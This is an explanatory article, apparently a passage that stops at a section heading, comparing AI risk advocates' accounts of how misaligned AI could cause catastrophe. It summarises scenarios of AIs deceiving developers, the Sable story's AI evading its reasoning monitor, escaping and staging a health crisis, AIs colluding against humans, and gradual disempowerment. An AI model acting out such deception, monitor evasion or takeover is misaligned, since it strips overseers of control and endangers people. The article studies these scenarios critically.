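# Disagreement among AI risk advocates about how a misaligned superintelligence would cause harm

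## What the complaint is and what a full explanation would contain

Some AI researchers, writers and employees of AI companies warn that AI systems more capable than people could end human life or permanently take control of the future from humans. They differ on how this would happen. Some expect an AI system to seize power within days, while others expect people to lose influence over decades without any such takeover. Some expect everyone to die, while others think most people would survive but no longer run the world.

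Critics complain that people who warn about misaligned superintelligence reach the same conclusion through explanations that differ and are sometimes incompatible, so anyone who refutes one explanation soon meets another. They argue that people who had really identified a danger should be able to say how it works. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Some of the people they criticize answer that having several routes to the same outcome makes that outcome more likely.

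The complaint matters in practice because a critic who wants to answer the case in detail must first decide which version of it to answer. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular topic, Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked which article or set of articles best argued for a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. He had thought of replying to a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but he worried that it was unrepresentative because Carlsmith had at first put the risk at only 5% before 2070. He leaned toward two other texts suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

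### Basic terms

An *advocate* is someone who argues in public, rightly or wrongly, that advanced AI poses a serious risk of existential catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, so two advocates who both predict one can have very different events in mind. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not accept. A misaligned system need not be malicious, and a weak one may do little damage. A *pathway*, which researchers also call a "threat model", is an account of the steps that lead from a misaligned system to harm.

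*Superintelligence* means an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work, but writers set different thresholds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) mean a system that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe AI "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in a critic's blog post, Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*).

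Grace gives a reason to distinguish a system slightly better than the best human from one smarter than all of humanity together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability. The first kind of system might therefore contribute a great deal to one research project and still fall far short of what a whole society can do. An argument that starts by defining AI as smarter than all of humanity together has already assumed much of what an argument about "superhuman" AI would need to prove.

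### The basic case

Grace began her essay for the research group AI Impacts by outlining what she took to be the basic case for AI risk, drawn from conversations and reading. She wanted to look for holes in it. The case has three steps.

The first step in the argument is that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be *goal-directed*, meaning roughly that it acts to bring about certain outcomes. Such systems are commercially valuable because a user can give them an objective instead of deciding every move. Training may also produce them unintentionally. According to "coherence arguments", a system whose choices conflict does worse by its own standards, which gives it some reason to make its preferences consistent. If it did this completely, it would become a *utility maximizer*, an agent that always picks whatever it expects to score best on one fixed scale of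 value.

The next claim is that the outcomes such systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody has a good way to specify human goals. Goals that are harmful in the long run can also be useful for a while. For example, a system told only to maximize a company's revenue earns well for its owner until it has enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Training may also instill a different goal from the intended one. *Power-seeking* underlies all of these problems. It means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy runs short, they compete for it.

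The last step in Grace's outline is that if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it. She bases this step on "at least one" of two claims: that superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly, or that it would gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources.

Logicians would call the outline as a whole a *conjunctive argument*, whose conclusion holds only if every one of its steps is true. The final step contains a *disjunctive argument*, whose conclusion holds if any one of several routes occurs. In short form, the case is

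goal-directed systems **and** bad goals **and** (rapid destruction **or** gradual accumulation of power).

The brackets leave open how the harm would happen. The outline does not specify a weapon, a number of AI systems, a date, or what happens to people after they lose control.

Grace shows how much the argument leaves out by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from most people's, and corporations command more resources and talent than any individual. With small changes the argument still reads well, yet few people regard corporations as a threat to human survival. Perhaps corporations pose no such threat because they consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough. In that case, Grace writes, the argument about AI has to mention these differences. She considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but did not see how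 anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Bensinger and colleagues use much the same frame. They argue that AI capabilities do not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely have goals, that these goals will very likely be wrong, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. They conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. People can thus accept nearly the same steps and still differ greatly in how alarmed they are.

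### Four questions

An explanation that filled in the outline would have to answer four questions:

1. Why are the AI's goals wrong?
2. How does AI gain power?
3. Is one system involved or many, and how fast do events move?
4. What finally happens to people?

Advocates describe more than one way an AI could end up with the wrong goals. In *specification gaming*, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. A commenter on the Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues gives an example from a 1998 paper, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution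 as an analogy. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, and it produced a species that enjoys ice cream, which would have been hard to predict.

Advocates also differ on how far a misaligned AI's goals would be from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. Another commenter on the Forum, who finds their overall conclusion fairly convincing, thinks their argument doesn't need so strong a claim, since a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous simply for having different preferences from everyone else. How far apart the goals are depends partly on how the misalignment arises. Grace observes that learning from a limited number of examples may leave only a small gap between human goals and the AI's, and nobody knows how small a gap is small enough. If training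 instead produces a system that merely pretends to share the intended goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

AI could gain power by seizing it or by being given it. In one family of accounts, a system behaves well until it can win, then turns on its makers (a "treacherous turn"). It seeks a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. In another family, people hand over work and decisions because the AI handles them better. Anyone who predicts a seizure must explain why taking over the world would be a sensible means to the system's ends. Grace points out that it would be a laughable way to pursue nearly any human goal, and gives her own wish for a good romance as an example. Anyone who predicts a gradual accumulation of power must explain how the gains would reach the AI, since the income from its work may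 go to the people who own it.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. A common reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI could help design better AI, which would then do the same. Grace replies that this feedback loop can run at very different speeds, and that technology already helps to improve technology without explosive growth. She adds that the outcome depends on the total amount of new thinking power. AI systems that together equal a million human civilizations could probably take over the world, but systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not. Many AIs might also compete with one another or side with different groups of people, which could complicate a takeover. Barnett disputes that AIs would coordinate almost perfectly and leave humans out.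 He also disputes that humanity gets only "one critical try" at making a powerful AI safe, a claim that is easier to defend if takeoff is fast.

The AI might kill people because they stand in its way, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. It might also leave them alive but powerless. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, with no seizure of power. Knowing who ends up in control does not settle what happens to people. Barnett himself expects that AIs will eventually be able to defeat all of humanity combined, and he thinks a benign takeover is very likely even if alignment succeeds.

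If each question had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations. Some are impossible or unlikely, because gradual disempowerment by definition involves no seizure of power and is hard to reconcile with a takeoff of a few days, but many remain. Two advocates may agree about why the AI's goals are wrong but disagree about takeoff speed, or agree on everything except whether anyone survives.

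### Five kinds of inconsistency

Critics who find the advocates inconsistent may have any of five things in mind.

The mildest form of disagreement is a difference in emphasis between compatible answers. In September 2026, when reporters were asking how software could kill billions of people, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* carried two answers about engineered disease. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project described an AI that tricks a human into building and releasing a virus, and Soares described an AI that makes its own life forms in an automated laboratory.

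Advocates do make conflicting predictions. Soares told the same outlet that the most likely outcome is the death of every human. Greenblatt, in his reply to Barnett, called literal extinction unlikely even if AI takes over.

Arguments can reach the same conclusion from premises that contradict each other. For example, one argument might depend on a single AI outpacing all its rivals, while another depends on many evenly matched AIs whose competition nobody can stop. Both may end in extinction, but they cannot both describe the same future. A participant in the Forum discussion had something like this in mind when he wrote of "multiple independent (and mutually incompatible) arguments" for the safety community's core claims.

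Advocates' arguments may also change over time. Early advocates put great weight on an AI that rapidly improves itself, while many later ones put more weight on what happens as developers add computing power. A change in someone's probability estimate is weaker evidence that their arguments have changed. When Carlsmith raised his estimate in 2022, Barnett could not tell whether Carlsmith had encountered new arguments or now found the old ones more convincing.

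Finally, advocates say little about the details of how the harm would happen. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the dangers of its work, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that stories of extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned superintelligence but cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs".

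The complaint covers several situations, which have to be judged separately because a different fact decides each one. When advocates emphasize different routes to harm, it matters whether either would deny the other's route. When they make rival predictions, it matters whether they disagree about whether a catastrophe would happen or only about how. When premises contradict each other, it matters who holds them, because one person who relies on both at once has made a mistake, while two people who each rely on one have an ordinary disagreement. When an advocate's argument has changed, the history matters, because the advocate may have learned something or may have looked for new support after the old support failed. An author who describes no route may have no workable one to offer, or may see several and decline to pick one.

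Answering one complaint can strengthen another. An advocate who responds to Kaveh's complaint about silence with a detailed scenario also gives Barnett and colleagues one more argument that differs from the rest.

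## Accounts in which an AI system seizes control

### From Bostrom to MIRI

The best-known early account of an AI takeover is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so it need not share human values. He added that almost any final goal would give the system reason to seek power, protect itself and keep its goals unchanged. As an example of what researchers now call specification gaming, he described a superintelligence that is told to make people smile and does so by paralyzing their faces into permanent grins.

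Bostrom expected a misaligned AI to behave well while it was weak, because people could shut it down or retrain it if it misbehaved. Good behavior in testing would therefore prove little about whether it was safe. The AI would improve its own abilities and prepare in secret, then act against people once nobody could stop it, a change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

He expected events to move quickly, and he expressed the reason as a ratio:

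rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

How fast an AI system improves depends on optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work itself, each improvement adds to the optimization power behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. A project only a few months ahead of its rivals might finish its takeoff before they began theirs, which would give one system a decisive strategic advantage. People might then die because the AI had another use for the Earth's material.

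MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, keeps most of this structure but differs on why an AI would have the wrong goals. Bensinger and colleagues distinguish choosing the right goal for an AI ("outer alignment") from getting any particular goal into it ("inner alignment"), and consider inner alignment the more fundamental problem. They think developers are nowhere near being able to cause a catastrophe like the permanent grins, because developers don't know how to make an AI want what they ask for.

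Developers make modern AI by automatically adjusting a large network until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand. This leaves room for goal misgeneralization. Bensinger and colleagues compare training to evolution and to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to associate certain acts with the whip without coming to care whether you live.

They share Bostrom's view of concealment and take it further, arguing that tests run while a system has no real chance of taking over provide little evidence of how it would behave if it had one. Developers who reject any candidate system with dangerous thoughts may only teach later candidates to hide such thoughts.

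Bensinger and colleagues explain how such a system would win by asking readers to imagine, at the least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would still take time, so Bensinger and colleagues don't expect technology to advance ten thousand times faster. They expect the AI to rely on simulation and careful planning, and to prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments. It could also prepare several takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed.

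The comparison makes the argument vivid, but much of the argument also depends on it. Few people would expect the rest of the world to defeat that nation. It is harder to say whether the first dangerous AI would resemble it or would be a weaker system that people could still resist.

Bensinger and colleagues give three reasons why people would die:

- The AI takes resources that people need to live.
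- It removes people because they could build a rival AI with different goals.
- Its industry grows so fast that heat and waste make the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that an AI might keep people around as trading partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Bensinger and colleagues answer that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon and forcefully. They don't claim to know the details, but they deny that this ignorance makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as someone who can't predict the winning lottery numbers still knows that most tickets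 lose.

### Two stories of a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument at book length and add a story. Before the story, they introduce an imaginary chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI but thinks disaster much less likely than they do, recounts several versions of this example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unrealistic, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily forever. In the next, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills everyone. In later versions, it prefers strings of nonsense or angry partners. The developers have the same aim each time, but a small change in what training instills can decide whether anyone survives.

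In the main story, a company called Galvanic has found that its AI, Sable, becomes much more capable when it runs on many more chips at once. The company sets Sable to work on hard mathematics overnight. Galvanic has trained Sable not to improve itself and uses a smaller AI to watch its reasoning, but Sable starts to reason in a form that the smaller AI does not catch. It decides to escape from the company's control and finds a way to pass its new aims on to the weaker version that Galvanic will sell to the public.

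Copies of that version find one another, acquire money and computing power, win over human helpers, and hold back rival companies. Sable could try to kill everyone at this point, but it still needs people to run the power stations and data centers. It also doesn't make itself as intelligent as it could, because it faces the same alignment problem as its makers and isn't sure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

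Sable causes a health crisis that only AI seems able to manage. People give it vast computing power to look for treatments and let AI replace the workers they have lost. Once machines can keep themselves running without human help, Sable solves its own alignment problem and becomes superintelligent. People die either because Sable kills them or because its industry ruins the planet.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to take the story in their book as a forecast, and the publisher calls it "one possible extinction scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have described thousands of superhuman AIs all waiting for a good moment to strike. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that they deliberately kept Sable, the story's AI, from improving itself much until it had disempowered humanity. He says they did this to show that the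 danger does not depend on rapid self-improvement.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, objected that the story depends on several improbable events all happening: the AI must decide on its weapons, everyone must give in to its threats, and the authorities must notice nothing. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replies that the AI, Sable, has backup plans and expects some of its moves to fail, so it doesn't need every event to go its way. Mowshowitz is right that an unlikely story can illustrate a likely kind of event, since any detailed account of next year's news would be improbable too. But his reply works only if the backup plans are good, which a story cannot establish.

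*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025, is a more detailed scenario. It follows a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and AI goes from expert programmer to superintelligence in less than a year. The systems' goals go wrong gradually, because training rewards the systems for looking successful and honest even when they are not. The company's researchers find evidence that their best system has been deceiving them, and its leaders must decide whether to slow down.

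AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on what the AI project's leaders decide after they see a warning. If they press on, the AI becomes indispensable to business, the government and the military. It later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense, and the AIs kill nearly everyone once they no longer need people. If the leaders slow down, they build a system that obeys them, and a small group of people gains enormous power.

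Alexander prefers this scenario to the Sable story. He calls it "boring" as praise, because the companies release the AI and give it control for ordinary commercial reasons. Sable has to use hacking, secret copies and a staged emergency to get what people would probably give it anyway. Mowshowitz reports that several other readers had the same thought, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the AI's task harder than it would be in reality so that skeptical readers would find its success more convincing.

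### Whether the danger requires a sudden jump

Alexander's main objection is to the new technique that makes Sable much more capable overnight, which he calls a deus ex machina. He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but he thinks it changes the kind of story Yudkowsky and Soares are telling. Instead of many competing AIs improving over several years, one AI goes from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a jump, while more moderate advocates doubt it. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider it likely, they should have spent more of the book defending it.

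Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, makes a broader version of this complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025). She observes that Yudkowsky and Soares mention a fast takeoff in two sentences of the book's introduction and never argue for it, though she thinks their conclusion needs it. They say that humanity gets only one real test, and Collier replies that people will have more than one attempt if AI improves continuously. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in between. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier draft by telling her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

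Harms defends that answer. He agrees that Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is at least somewhat likely. But he argues that three of the book's claims hold however fast AI improves: that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, that nearly any goal makes power useful, and that we get only a single test. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that we have only one chance to deflect. Earlier space missions would have taught us a good deal, but a miss would still be fatal. People might likewise learn from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but that wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

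In her reply beneath his post, Collier conceded that her description of the takeoff had been too extreme. She restated her objection, which was now that the story needs a large break between Sable and all earlier systems, whatever its cause. In the story, Sable thinks for sixteen hours, discovers that it can evade its training, and has a workable plan for taking over the world within months. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Sable's earlier versions already had similar wishes but were not yet clever enough to act on them, and that the story relies on several technical advances of a familiar kind.

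Collier also questioned whether intelligence alone would be enough for an AI to take over. Biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would require many slow real-world experiments. She expects a wide range of AI systems that outperform human experts but still cannot take over by themselves. What happens in that range would depend partly on how people respond.

Harms and Collier are each right about a different claim. Harms shows that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, and that a mistake nobody survives can, by definition, be made only once. But Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Collier is criticizing that certainty. People who have spent years with nearly dangerous systems might be much better prepared for a system that could kill everyone than people who face one suddenly. Being as certain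 as Yudkowsky and Soares requires believing either that people won't have those years or that the experience won't help enough.

Buck Shlegeris, who studies ways to control untrustworthy AI at Redwood Research, identifies this as the missing step. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he says he has considerable sympathy with the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But by the time anyone can build it, he adds, the world may have years of experience with powerful AI, and researchers may have seen many systems misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore assume that these differences would not change the outcome. Shlegeris thinks they would, and he complains that the book hardly mentions the issue. He finds the Sable story solid. His one quibble is that engineers would have increased the number of chips step by step, though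 he doubts this would have saved a careless company.

The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar view from a more optimistic starting point. He wrote a short critical review of the book, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger protested that critics keep misreading MIRI as calling present safety research irrelevant to superintelligence, when it actually claims the research is insufficient. MacAskill asked in response how anyone could be so confident of that, given that near-human AI might help with the research and people might gain extra time.

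MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", somewhere from 1% to 40%, and has put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. His best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, a year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at the current rate, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger accelerations. Bensinger had read the review as written by someone who wasn't very worried, but after talking to Shlegeris he admitted that he had been too confident in that reading.

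These reviewers dispute the book's certainty, but they all share its central fear that a misaligned AI might take over. Shlegeris calls the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He would gladly endorse the weaker thesis that nobody knows whether humanity will survive and that AI developers are not on course to show their systems are safe.

### Arguments that do not rest on a story

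In his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith tried to state the case for worry without relying on a particular sequence of events. The report concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business and persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises about the period before 2070. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

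1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
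6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This 5% estimate made Barnett wonder whether the report was representative. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. A change of that size does not require a new theory of how AI would take over, since raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% each would bring the product to about 12%.

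The premises leave most of the four questions open. The goals might go wrong through specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The power-seeking may come from one system or from many that never coordinate, and the takeoff may be fast or slow. The premises also don't require anyone to die, since the fifth concerns disempowerment and the sixth separately covers whether that is a catastrophe. Sable's story and the first ending of *AI 2027* would both satisfy all six premises. Carlsmith's fourth premise also allows for AI systems that do great and visible damage before anyone has lost control for good, which Sable avoids doing. He gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40%, partly because people could notice such damage and correct their course.

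Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, departs furthest from the classic argument about goals. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data center and asks whether it might turn on everyone else. He rejects the view that this could not happen because AI only does what people tell it to do. He also rejects the view that power-seeking follows almost inevitably from training an AI to achieve goals. The second view, he argues, assumes that AI pursues one narrow aim with perfect consistency, but the systems companies build are psychologically more complicated. They learn from huge amounts of human writing and can take on many humanlike characters.

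Amodei still thinks an AI system could become dangerous. It might pick up rebellion from science fiction, or carry a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion, such as that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals. It might come to believe it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or develop something like a paranoid or violent personality. Some of these systems would want power, but Amodei thinks this desire could be part of a warped character rather than a calculated means to another end. He thinks people can take the danger seriously without knowing which of these will happen. If AI is highly capable, acts on its own and is hard to control, he expects some of its strange behavior to be persistent and destructive.

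Amodei's version is easier to defend than the classic argument in that it does not require all or most capable systems to converge on power-seeking, so an AI that behaves well does not count against it. Its weakness is that it gives no reason to expect catastrophe as the normal result. Amodei therefore treats power-seeking as something companies can look for and train away, whereas Bensinger and colleagues doubt that present methods can remove it.

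### Where these accounts agree and conflict

| Account | Why the goals are wrong | How AI gains power | How many systems, and how fast | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Goals unrelated to human values, or badly specified | Hides its aims while weak, then strikes | Probably one, in a fast takeoff | Probably extinction |
| Bensinger and colleagues | Training instills unpredictable goals | Hides its aims, then wins through superior technology | Number left open; fast | Extinction |
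| Sable story | Training instills unpredictable goals | Escapes, then creates a crisis so that people hand over control | One AI in many copies; a sudden jump, then a longer struggle | Extinction |
| *AI 2027* | Training rewards the appearance of success and honesty | Becomes indispensable, then strikes | A few rivals; less than a year | Nearly everyone dies, or a small group of people rules |
| Carlsmith | Several possible causes | Seeks power in ways that people fail to correct | One or many; any speed | Disempowerment, with or without extinction |
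| Amodei | Warped characters and strange beliefs, among other causes | Left open | Possibly millions of copies; no set speed | Left open |

The accounts agree most about the second question. In nearly all of them, an AI seeks power because power is useful to it, people fail to stop it in time, and it avoids open conflict while it would still lose. Amodei's is a partial exception, because he doubts that the usefulness of power alone would lead most systems to seek it.

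These accounts give different explanations for why an AI system's goals would be wrong, but the explanations are often compatible. For example, developers could specify one system's goal badly and fail to instill the intended goal in another. The accounts do conflict over how often training goes wrong in a dangerous way. Bensinger and colleagues expect this nearly every time with present methods, while Amodei considers it a serious possibility.

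The accounts conflict less over whether one AI or several take over than over what people can learn before it is too late. Collier cites *AI 2027* as a scenario in which competing AIs improve gradually and people have plenty of chances to catch them. Harms cites it as an intelligence explosion that kills everyone, in which competition mostly makes the companies more reckless. Both descriptions fit the scenario. An advocate who expects useful warnings has a reason to put the risk at 10% that is unavailable to one who expects the warnings to come too late or people to learn too little from them.

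Even people who agree that AI will take over disagree about whether it would kill everyone. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction because a superintelligence would have no use for people. Shlegeris doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, and he points out that a more capable AI might kill fewer people. A system that can barely win may have to kill people to do so, even if it would rather not, whereas a vastly superior one could take what it wanted without a war. A faster takeoff could therefore result in fewer deaths.

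In both stories, people also willingly give the AI much of its power before it turns on them. Shlegeris thinks people might cede control to systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Other advocates, including Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, have asked what would happen if people kept handing over power and no AI ever needed to attack.

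## Accounts in which people lose control without a seizure

### Systems that pursue what people can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with one system surprising its makers and seizing power. He described two other ways one could happen and expected them to interact. In both, people already use AI across much of the economy before things go badly wrong.

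His first account starts from a limit of machine learning, which tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well. This suits goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. AI would widen this gap by searching through far more strategies than people can.

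Institutions would come to rely on substitutes for what people care about. Companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. A police force that aims for fewer complaints could end up suppressing them. Investors would still own their shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they influence the world.

Christiano describes specification gaming on the scale of a whole society. AI systems end up with the wrong goals because people choose targets they can measure, and they gain power because people adopt whatever hits those targets. The process involves many systems and takes years. People lose the ability to steer society, though many grow richer for a while as this happens. Christiano does not predict any deaths in this scenario. He imagines humanity spreading through the stars, with today's human values as one rather weak influence among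 many.

### Systems that fail together

Christiano's second account concerns systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to perform well, since people give more work to systems that do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought they might be common because influence is useful for almost any goal. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear unless people made a special effort to prevent them.

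These systems would at first be useful and look harmless. A few might fail in public, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People might respond so well to small failures that they never see a medium-sized one, which would have warned them to pay for a larger fix.

In Christiano's account, society would eventually depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a collapse than from continued good behavior. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make some of them misbehave, which would worsen the crisis and cause others to fail. Christiano expects a great deal of visible destruction but gives no death toll. People could not recover as they do from ordinary disasters, because they could not remove the powerful systems left behind. He also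 describes a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

One reviewer of the post called this a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal in many systems across society. The comparison fits because these systems have much the same motives as Bostrom's superintelligence. But none of them has to become more powerful than all the others, and they don't have to plan the collapse together if one crisis gives them all the same opportunity.

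Failures that spread this way could be hard to anticipate. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when many AI agents share a weakness, one unusual input can make them all wrong at once. Someone monitoring them would see confident agents that had checked the work and agreed. Ordinary errors can therefore cause failures across many systems even if no AI seeks influence, although the systems would not resist repair afterward.

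### Competition without a leader

Andrew Critch wanted to show that humanity could die out without any single person or AI being the cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend toward the same result whichever participants carry out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look at something, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different moments.

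In his main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can supply everything they need. They find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to inspect. Meanwhile, customers enjoy cheap goods and displaced workers receive generous payments, so harm is hard to prove in court.

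By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or ruin things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until everyone dies.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate and keep up. Both versions end the same way, because competition to produce more still rewards companies for leaving people out. In a fast version, automated trading organizations are covering the Earth with factories within about two years. In a separate story, two countries build systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response does not help if they have orders to retaliate whenever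 the system reports an attack.

Readers disagreed about whether the AI in the production web has the wrong goals. Christiano objected that it is misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would compete just as hard and then spend the proceeds as they wished. Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult less. The AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

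Critch's account describes how a catastrophe might happen even if each AI served its owners well enough that they chose to keep it running. It does not show that perfectly aligned AI would destroy humanity, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and was willing to call the companies misaligned.

Christiano also doubted that competition would punish companies much for looking after people. He imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. By the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, he reckoned, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the owner does even better and keeps this fraction of the original share:

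10,000^(0.95/0.99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worried more about the time and effort needed to reach agreements. He thought companies would come to rely on whichever of their parts made deals fastest, and that those parts would tend to have simpler aims than human welfare. Christiano asked why rival companies would cooperate with each other better than their home countries do. Their disagreement is partly about how much looking after people would slow a company down, which nobody has measured. Humane companies can survive for a very long time if they lose only a few percent of their growth, but they may not last a year if they have to wait days for human approval while competitors act in seconds.

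In a 2024 post quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

### Institutions that no longer need people

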